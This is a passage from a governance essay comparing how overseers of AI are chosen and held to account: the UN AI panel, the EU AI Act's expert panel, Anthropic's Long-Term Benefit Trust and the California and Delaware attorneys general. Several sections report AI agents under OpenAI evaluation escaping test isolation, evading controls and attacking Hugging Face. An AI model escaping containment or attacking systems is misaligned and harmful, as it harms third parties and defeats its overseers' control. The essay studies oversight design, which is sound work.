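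The UN could have used a stricter model, which Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The main expert committee would exclude anyone who worked for industry or government or earned significant consulting income from either, though former employees could serve. This rule would have kept out all four company researchers, who may know things about unreleased models that academics don't. To keep some of that knowledge, Morse and colleagues proposed a separate industry council and allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

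### Conflicts of interest

The Assembly required candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone.

The panel did not publish its members' declarations with its first report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, compared this with the practice of other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable public database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its declarations and to set up a committee with rules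 for when members must withdraw from a discussion. They stress that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture. Dignum does not oppose the idea of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that a donor changed any of the panel's findings. But if the declarations of interest had been public from the start, readers could have checked them for relevant interests before the panel published its assessment of an incident at OpenAI.

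### The Assembly's vote

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not record a position.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She was objecting to the panel's existence, so no selection method could have met that objection. Newsday reported that she also complained about "the non-transparent way" the panel was chosen. That complaint has some merit, because the UN has published little about the scoring. It would have been stronger if the United States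 had pressed for more openness in August 2025, when the Assembly set the method without a vote.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this might be a conflict of interest. The UN's biography describes him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine couldn't vote against him alone, because it had to accept or reject all 40 candidates together, or abstain.

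A vote on a whole slate therefore gives governments little control over individual members, and in this case most of the power lay with whoever drew up the list. To block one weak candidate, governments would have had to reject 39 others less than five months before the first report was due. The members' terms began on 12 February, so governments had about a week to look into the 40 candidates.

Separate votes on each name would have given governments more control, which they could have used to keep out scientists whose findings they disliked. Blocs of states could also have traded votes. And since the list had to balance regions, disciplines and genders, striking out a few names might have upset that balance. These are good reasons to vote on a slate, but a slate vote doesn't make the members accountable.

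The Assembly voted before the members had done any work on the panel, and the terms it set for the panel include no procedure for removing a member. UN rules on the conduct of experts apply to the members, who have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. All 40 appointments end on 11 February 2029, and the Assembly has not said whether members can serve again. It could reappoint them all, which would mean no rotation, or replace them all at once and lose their experience. Members have no formal role in choosing their successors, unlike the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

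The Assembly has some power over the panel as a whole. It can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in a review due in 2027, and it can question the co-chairs up to twice a year. The panel also depends on voluntary donations, which have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. A donor could stop paying if it disliked a report, but this would punish every member for the work of a few, and the work it disliked might be good.

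Governments have much more control over the IPCC, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line. This makes governments more likely to accept the findings, but it also slows the work and gives each government a chance to weaken the wording. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. The UN, by contrast, does not review or approve the AI panel's findings. Weak accountability does limited harm in a body that only advises, because governments can ignore its advice. Estlund's objection to rule by experts is weak here for the same reason.

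### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting of governments on AI that month. The report's central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel also said that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late for action to help. It found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Members broadly agreed with the report but did not have to endorse every point.

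Tucker and colleagues criticised this broad agreement because the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists. They also noted that the panel warned about developers testing their own systems but relied heavily on developers' evidence. They could not see why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's most prominent members research. The report does discuss jobs, children's safety, languages and inequality, so their complaint is about emphasis. Unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether that emphasis came from the evidence or from the choice of members.

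In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's definition of AI because it leaves out the people who develop and train the models. He fears that governments will copy the definition and pay too little attention to those people.

A similar dispute followed the panel's first brief, in September. The brief covered a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system. The agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control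 more capable agents.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability. This is a little unfair, since the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But it did call the agents' tendency to adopt their own goals the more serious concern. Weak corporate oversight and this tendency may both have contributed, and which deserves more attention is partly a value judgement. A panel with more lawyers and fewer computer scientists might well have started with liability. The choice of members can therefore influence what governments worry about, even when the panel has no power over governments.

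### The EU's panel and its power to issue alerts

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts with more influence over companies than the UN panel has. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects its members. Article 68 requires them to have scientific or technical expertise in AI and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 rules allow up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms and can be reappointed. The Commission must ensure fair representation by gender and geography. It consults a board of member states' representatives on the number of experts, but neither that board nor the European Parliament votes on the names.

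Article 90 lets this panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, a category with stricter duties. The Commission may then demand documents from the company and evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

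An alert doesn't force the Commission to do any of this, but it can start a process that ends with a company losing access to one of the world's largest markets. This makes it more important who is selected.

Suppose a new model helps users attack power grids much more effectively than its developer's tests suggested. If the UN panel writes about the problem, the developer gets some bad publicity. If the EU panel issues an alert, officials may ask to see the developer's internal test results. The developer would benefit from a panel that was slow to suspect problems, while its competitors would benefit from one that was quick to suspect the developer. Influencing a few appointments could be cheaper than fighting each investigation later, and harder for the public to notice. A panel that was too reluctant to issue alerts could also do damage without making any visible decision. The Commission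 can investigate without an alert, but a company could cite the panel's silence as a sign that its model was safe.

The EU therefore has better reasons than the UN to insist on independence from industry. The four company researchers on the UN panel could not join the EU panel without leaving their jobs. The Act also requires each expert to make a public declaration of interests, which Tucker and colleagues want the UN to require too. These rules deprive the EU panel of some inside knowledge, and they don't stop an expert from hoping for a job at an AI company later.

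Reappointment creates a different risk, because the Commission receives the alerts, decides whether to act on them and also decides who gets another two years. An expert may worry about losing her place if she keeps sending alerts that the Commission would rather not deal with, perhaps because it wants AI companies to invest in Europe. Renewal makes her accountable, but to the institution she may need to embarrass. A single longer term would protect her better, though the Commission would then find it harder to remove an expert who turned out to be careless.

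## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: overseers who choose their successors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps to oversee the company, which makes the Claude models. The Trust has five seats and can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. When a seat becomes vacant, the remaining trustees choose who fills it. The trustees therefore depend mainly on one another, whereas an expert on the EU panel who wants another term has to keep the Commission's confidence. Learned societies have long used this method, known as co-option, but here it determines who elects most of the board of a leading AI developer.

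### How five trustees control four board seats

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these rights, together with the common practice of paying directors in shares, push a board to put stockholders' finances first. The company thought this would serve the public badly if AI had very large externalities (costs or benefits for people outside a transaction). For example, if a hacker used a poor model to force a hospital to close, patients would be harmed without ever having had a customer's chance to refuse to pay for the model.

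Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a Delaware legal form whose directors balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only stockholders could elect or remove those directors, so the company gave the trust a special class of stock, Class T. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, this stock lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters.

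The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, starting with one of five. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which uses the final prospectus. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this right has no expiry date.

Trustees are paid for their time but hold no equity in the company. They serve one-year terms, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explained make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the trust's design, so they know the arrangement well but are not neutral judges of it. They say trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new appointments and consider their views. Zinner adds that the trustees, who decide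 by majority vote, must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. These requirements let the company object to an appointment but do not let it veto one.

Anthropic's registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company and ask it for information, although it may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. The company must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

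If the chief executive wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trustees couldn't forbid it. They could advise against the release and, if the directors they elected did nothing, replace those directors. The four new directors could then outvote the other three and order management to stop, but only if all four voted together and took their seats before the release. It is also uncertain whether the decision would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule reserving such decisions for the board.

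### The director who needs a second approval

Zinner found that one of the four board seats the trust fills requires an additional approval. Reportedly, a board committee can refuse the trust's candidate for that seat and send the choice to a vote of the company's employees. The company has announced a class of employee stock, Class E, that carries votes on a few limited matters and no financial rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. This is consistent with an employee vote on a director but doesn't confirm one.

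The rule would matter a good deal if the report is right, because the trust's majority is only one seat. The trust alone would choose three directors, and a shareholder vote that the founders control would choose another three. The seventh, whom the committee and the employees had accepted, could break a tie among the other six.

Employees would have some advantages as voters. They may know about safety problems that trustees never hear of, and some took the job because they care about those problems. But they work for the managers the director would supervise, and many also own shares in the company. They might well side with management, as OpenAI's employees did when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. An employee vote would make the director answerable to more people within the company, but not to anyone outside it.

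### Who has served

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research organisation. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity, and Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supported projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

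Of the founding trustees, only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains. Matheny and Christiano had already left when Anthropic (2026) announced in January 2026 that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees Anthropic's main competitor.

The trustees appointed since then have come from different fields. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and previously worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and helped lead the state's working group on frontier AI models. Ben Bernanke, who joined that July, chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises. Anthropic expected him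 to help it study how AI changes the economy.

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became the trust's first physicist in October. He was on one of the teams that found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and later served as Harvard's dean of science. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he has written about how hard AI-assisted research is to reproduce if a model answers the same question differently each time.

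The trust had vacancies throughout 2026. It had three members from January until Bernanke joined, three again after Cuéllar left in August, and four once Stubbs arrived. One seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Two votes could have been enough to choose Stubbs, since two is a majority of three trustees.

For five months, the trustees lacked the board majority they were entitled to because a seat was empty. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had elected as a director, resigned in May, and loops found that the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the company charter of the time let the chief executive break a tie.

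### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, after about seven months as a trustee, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When he joined the trust, he was planning to return to Stanford University that summer, so it seems unlikely that he became a trustee to get a job at the company. The move also does not show that he had been lenient towards the company's managers.

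It does show a gap in the trust's protection against financial interests. A trustee can't own shares, because the company wants trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job has a reason to please management, and the job could be worth far more than a small shareholding. Any rules the trust has about later employment did not prevent a trustee from moving to the company he had been overseeing. A waiting period of two or three years would reduce the temptation, but it would also discourage some able people in mid-career from serving.

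When trustees choose trustees, one who is negotiating for a job at Anthropic could also help choose the people who will oversee his work there. Cuéllar was in office when the trust appointed Bernanke and presumably had a vote. About a month later, he joined the management that Bernanke and the other trustees are supposed to check. Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that Cuéllar was discussing the job when the trust voted, and Bernanke's qualifications don't depend on who supported him.

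### What co-option does for competence and independence

A small group of trustees can look for the skills it lacks, which a mass electorate can't easily do. The later appointments seem to have done this, since each added a field the trust was missing. Sitting trustees also know what the work involves. They have seen what the company tells them and what it leaves out, and can ask candidates how they would deal with that.

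It is more doubtful that the trustees have chosen people with the right skills. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four in office in November 2026 had made a career of AI safety research, as Christiano had. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Even if trustees mainly need to be good judges of people, because they choose directors and don't test models, whoever appoints an expert must be able to recognise one, as Viehoff argued about expert offices. Trustees who can't follow a technical dispute will find it hard to tell whether a prospective director could.

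Their choices for the board show the same preference for experienced leaders. According to loops, they elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic noted that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is useful for deciding whether a risky product is ready, even though AI is a very different product. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and both will depend heavily on other people to explain what a model can do.

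The trust does better at limiting investors' influence. Anthropic raised about $117 billion after costs from a public share sale and a private sale alongside it, both completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the buyers were the company's suppliers of chips and computing power, who profit when it grows. None of these investors can dismiss a trustee or vote on a new one. An investor who thought the trust's directors were too cautious could sell its shares or complain.

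Co-option should also provide continuity, because experienced members stay on while new ones learn, but this depends on trustees wanting to stay. The trust has had a lot of turnover, with nine people serving in a little over three years. When the share sale closed, Bernanke had been a trustee for about four months and Stubbs for about one, and only Shah remembered the trust's early decisions at first hand.

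### The closed circle

The trust's published procedure has no open call for candidates. Anyone could apply to join the UN panel, but a capable person unknown to the trustees has no obvious way to be considered for the trust. Trustees can search widely but don't have to, and people who search through their own contacts tend to find others with similar careers.

The first group had links of this kind. Robinson later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the same movement. The four later trustees come from a different circle, and all had held posts in the US government or advised it. Stubbs, for example, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises on defence and technology. Such people know how large institutions fail and may be harder for a company to intimidate. But the trust is supposed to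 consider everyone whom AI affects, and people who have spent their careers near the American government may share assumptions, for example about how much risk to accept to stay ahead of China. Manin's argument that elections favour distinguished people seems to apply even more strongly when the only voters are five eminent people.

The company's influence adds to this problem, because its board picked the first trustees, who then helped pick the next ones. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in the original selection could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

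The Nominating and Governance Committee, which receives advance notice of each new trustee's appointment, includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. On most large American boards, an executive could not sit on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that she can because the trust elects a majority of the directors, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and exempts it from needing an independent committee. She can't use her seat to block an appointment, but trustees who want a good working relationship with the company may avoid candidates she dislikes.

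### Who can hold a trustee to account

If a trustee performs badly, the other trustees can decline to renew the seat after a year. Morley and colleagues describe no power for anyone outside the trust to dismiss a trustee for poor judgement. They compare the trust to a hospital or similar nonprofit, whose directors also choose their successors. But a hospital is subject to licensing rules and malpractice law, and other institutions can step in if its directors are careless. The comparison is weakest on this point, since Anthropic's founders created the trust partly because they believed that laws and norms did not yet limit AI companies in this way.

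The trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a stated aim instead of looking after particular beneficiaries. The trust agreement allowed the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough, to enforce it in court. A court could then deal with trustees who ignored the trust's purpose, though probably not with trustees who pursued it unwisely. The public has no such right, although the trustees are meant to weigh its interests against the stockholders'. If the trustees gave too much weight to profit, the people best placed to sue would be those who had gained from it.

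The trustees' one-year terms don't produce rotation because, Zinner reports, they can be renewed without limit. Shah has served since 2023, which must have taken about three renewals, and he could in principle stay for decades. An Athenian councillor also served for one year, but he could serve only twice in his life, so the city had to keep finding new people. Four of the first five trustees have left, but no term limit forced them out.

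Short renewable terms may even make a trustee less independent. If one of four trustees wants to replace a director whom the other three admire, the three can wait a few months for the dissenter's term to end and decline to renew it, without having to accuse anyone of misconduct. A single, longer, nonrenewable term would protect the dissenter, as it would an expert on the EU panel, and would guarantee an opening for someone new. In both cases, it would also make a poor member harder to remove.

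### Whether stockholders or founders could overrule the trust

In the trust's first three years, critics worried less about who the trustees were than about whether they had real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check because the company had not published the trust agreement. The post added that a trust meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives could easily be weak even if nobody had tried to sabotage it. In October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

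Anthropic and its lawyers acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, since few people get such a design right at the first attempt. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders. They could do the same with the board, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors, which Zinner dates to February 2026.

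The designers are right that somebody needs to be able to stop trustees who abuse their position, and that trustees who choose one another can't be relied on to do it. The critics are also right that the trust most needs to be able to defy stockholders. Strengthening the failsafe against bad trustees also strengthens it against good ones. Who holds it therefore matters most, and a group with a large financial stake is a poor choice.

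The 2026 filings show that a single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public investors share the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares ordinarily carry no vote. Outside investors therefore have much less chance of overruling the trust than AI Lab Watch feared. But Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

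This makes the trust stronger against investors than against the company's own leaders. If investors demanded a reckless release and the founders resisted, the trust would hardly be needed. The harder case is when the founders themselves want the release, perhaps because they believe a rival would otherwise build something worse. Two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, and the trustees would need support from employees who work for them. The trustees could still make the decision slow, public and embarrassing, which may help a lot, but they could not be sure of stopping the release.

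The balance will shift as founders leave, because their special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust would keep its four directors, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The five trustees would have more control over Anthropic than anyone else, and would still choose their own successors.

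## Elected overseers: the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI, and elected regulators elsewhere

The public has no vote on who joins Anthropic's trust. In 2016 Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, told The New Yorker that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" vote for the members of a new board that would help govern it. He said that if he weren't part of OpenAI, he would want to know why its leaders got to decide what happened to him.

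OpenAI never held such an election. The directors of its nonprofit choose new directors, much as Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees. Altman returned to the idea in June 2023, when he told a Bloomberg conference that the board could fire him and should eventually be democratised to all of humanity. By that November, the board that was supposed to represent humanity consisted of three OpenAI co-founders and three outsiders, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Four of the six dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. Stokel-Walker recalls that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

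In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety committee with Altman as one of its members. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the AI critic Gary Marcus compared this with the 2016 remark and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world". Altman left the committee a few months later, but nobody outside OpenAI gained a vote on who sat on it. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had given ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting the public's views on how AI models should behave, but the people consulted could not appoint or remove anyone.

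### The attorneys general and their conditions

Voters have indirect influence over OpenAI through the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, and both states elect theirs for four-year terms. Attorneys general also supervise charities. A charity has no owners who could sue its directors for misusing its money, so the law lets the attorney general act for the people the charity is meant to benefit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits everyone. The beneficiaries whom Delaware's attorney general represents are therefore "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

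Delaware's attorney general, who oversees OpenAI, is elected by a small fraction of the world's population. The Delaware Department of Elections' *Results* page for November 2026 lists 810,407 registered voters, or about one for every 10,000 people alive. California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI because the company operates and holds charitable assets there.

In 2024 OpenAI planned a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, investigated the plan and pressed OpenAI to change it. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation. In October 2025 Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

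The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can demand safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings.

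The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI also requires senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review any of these steps at the foundation's expense. The agreement lasts until both sides consent to end it.

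None of this lets an attorney general choose a director or approve a model. The notice period gives Bonta three weeks to object or prepare a lawsuit, but no veto. A Californian who thinks OpenAI is reckless can vote for a tougher attorney general. That attorney general can press the foundation, but its directors may not act, and public anger could weaken at each step.

Critics gave the conditions mixed reviews. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, counted 20 concessions. It called the outcome a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported that experts and advocates saw many ways the company could end up in charge of the nonprofit that nominally controls it.

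Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee who now sits on the foundation's board, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees.

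The conditions also reflect who elects the attorneys general. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise that OpenAI will stay in California alongside the protections for safety and charitable assets. The agreement mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. Bonta had reason to want this, since Californians elect him. If a stricter safety condition had made OpenAI likely to move to Texas, Californians would have borne the whole loss of jobs and tax revenue, while people everywhere would have shared the gain in safety. An official who answers only to Californians therefore has a reason to ask for less safety than humanity would want.

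### California's lawsuit

The 2025 conditions dealt mostly with who could stop a release. In July 2026, before any release, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The foundation's safety committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, so testing was part of its job.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

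Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It says it has since tightened those controls and added monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

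The financial penalty could be trivial. California law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the foundation and one by the company, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person who was misled as a separate violation. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. Such an order could change how the company tests its models.

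An attorney general has legal powers that the UN's scientific panel lacks, such as the power to subpoena documents. Even so, California has struggled to get information from OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports Bonta's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on written instructions to control models during testing. The state's lawyers will need technical advisers to judge whether those methods are adequate. When Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, it hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, but its announcement mentions no outside expert on AI safety.

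The attorneys general have a special role at OpenAI because it began as a charity. They have no such authority over Anthropic, which has always been a business, but they could sue it under consumer law, as any state can. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was the first to sue OpenAI, according to GigaLaw's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Cites 'Litany of Harms' Caused by ChatGPT*. He accused it of releasing a product it knew to be unsafe for users.

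### AI in the elections of 2026

Both Bonta and Jennings faced voters in 2026. Bonta had given Californians some chance to judge his work on AI. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng (2026) reported at the time, in *Rob Bonta*, that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. KQED's interview *AG Rob Bonta Breaks Down California’s Legal Fights with Trump* also covered the investigation.

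The Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026) reports that Bonta promised to counter the Trump administration, which he had sued more than 50 times, while his Republican opponent, Michael Gates, promised to support local governments and spend more on local policing. OpenAI was not the main subject of Bonta's campaign. He had 63.6% of the votes counted early on election night. He sued OpenAI thirteen days later, so Californians voted before they could read the complaint. He may have wanted to keep the case out of the campaign, or his lawyers may have needed that long to prepare it.

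A Californian who admired Bonta's work on AI but disliked his views on policing had one vote to express both opinions. The problem is worse in Delaware, where the attorney general's office has unusually broad duties. According to WHYY's *Delaware election 2026* (2026), the office's roughly 500 employees prosecute all felonies, advise every state agency and investigate every police shooting. A voter could reasonably choose an attorney general based on those duties and ignore OpenAI.

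The Delaware race was fairly open to outsiders. Jennings had two challengers in the Democratic primary, a civil rights lawyer named Dwayne Bensing and a shop owner named Patty Rickman, who would have been the first Delaware attorney general without a law licence. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for an advertising blitz, which raised tensions between the candidates. Jennings won the primary easily (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*) and kept her office in November, when Democrats won every statewide race (Baker, 2026, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*).

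The advertisements show that people connected with the industry considered the office worth spending money on, but the easy win gives no reason to think the advertising decided the result. Manin observed that elections favour candidates whom the rich are willing to fund. When the rich include companies the winner will oversee, campaign money also gives those companies a way to capture the office. Trying this is cheaper in Delaware than in California, because reaching the whole electorate costs much less.

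### Facebook's votes and the problem of a global electorate

A worldwide election like the one Altman described would avoid the bias towards one state, but someone would have to decide who could vote. Facebook tried a version of this between 2009 and 2012. After users protested against a change to its terms of service, the company promised to hold a vote on any proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind Facebook only if at least 30% of active users voted.

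| Vote | Votes cast | Approximate active users | Turnout | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new terms | 666,000 | 200 million | 0.33% | 60 million | 74% in favour |
| June 2012, new data policy | 343,000 | 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% against |
| December 2012, end of user votes | 669,000 | 1 billion | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% against |

Facebook went ahead each time. In the last vote, users voted more than seven to one against a plan to abolish voting, and the company abolished it because turnout was about 1/400 of the required level. When Facebook later created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts, it picked the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other members.

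The low turnout doesn't show that people would ignore an election for an AI governance board. Facebook asked users to compare long legal documents, which is duller than choosing between candidates, and many probably never noticed the vote. But the threshold would have been hard to reach even with a lively campaign, because 30% of a billion people is about twice the number who vote in an American presidential election. A much lower threshold would have let a small, organised group set the rules for everyone.

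A vote among ChatGPT's users would leave out people who don't use it but could be harmed by it, such as the owners of a website that an escaped AI agent attacks. The organisers would also have to stop people or AI agents from voting through several accounts. A vote among all the world's adults would be fairer in principle, but no one has a list of them like the one Facebook had of its users, and some governments would not let their citizens vote freely. If each country chose one representative, a citizen of Iceland would have thousands of times as much influence as a citizen of India. Each way of defining the electorate would favour different candidates, and whoever defined it would not have been elected by it.

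### When voters should be able to remove an official

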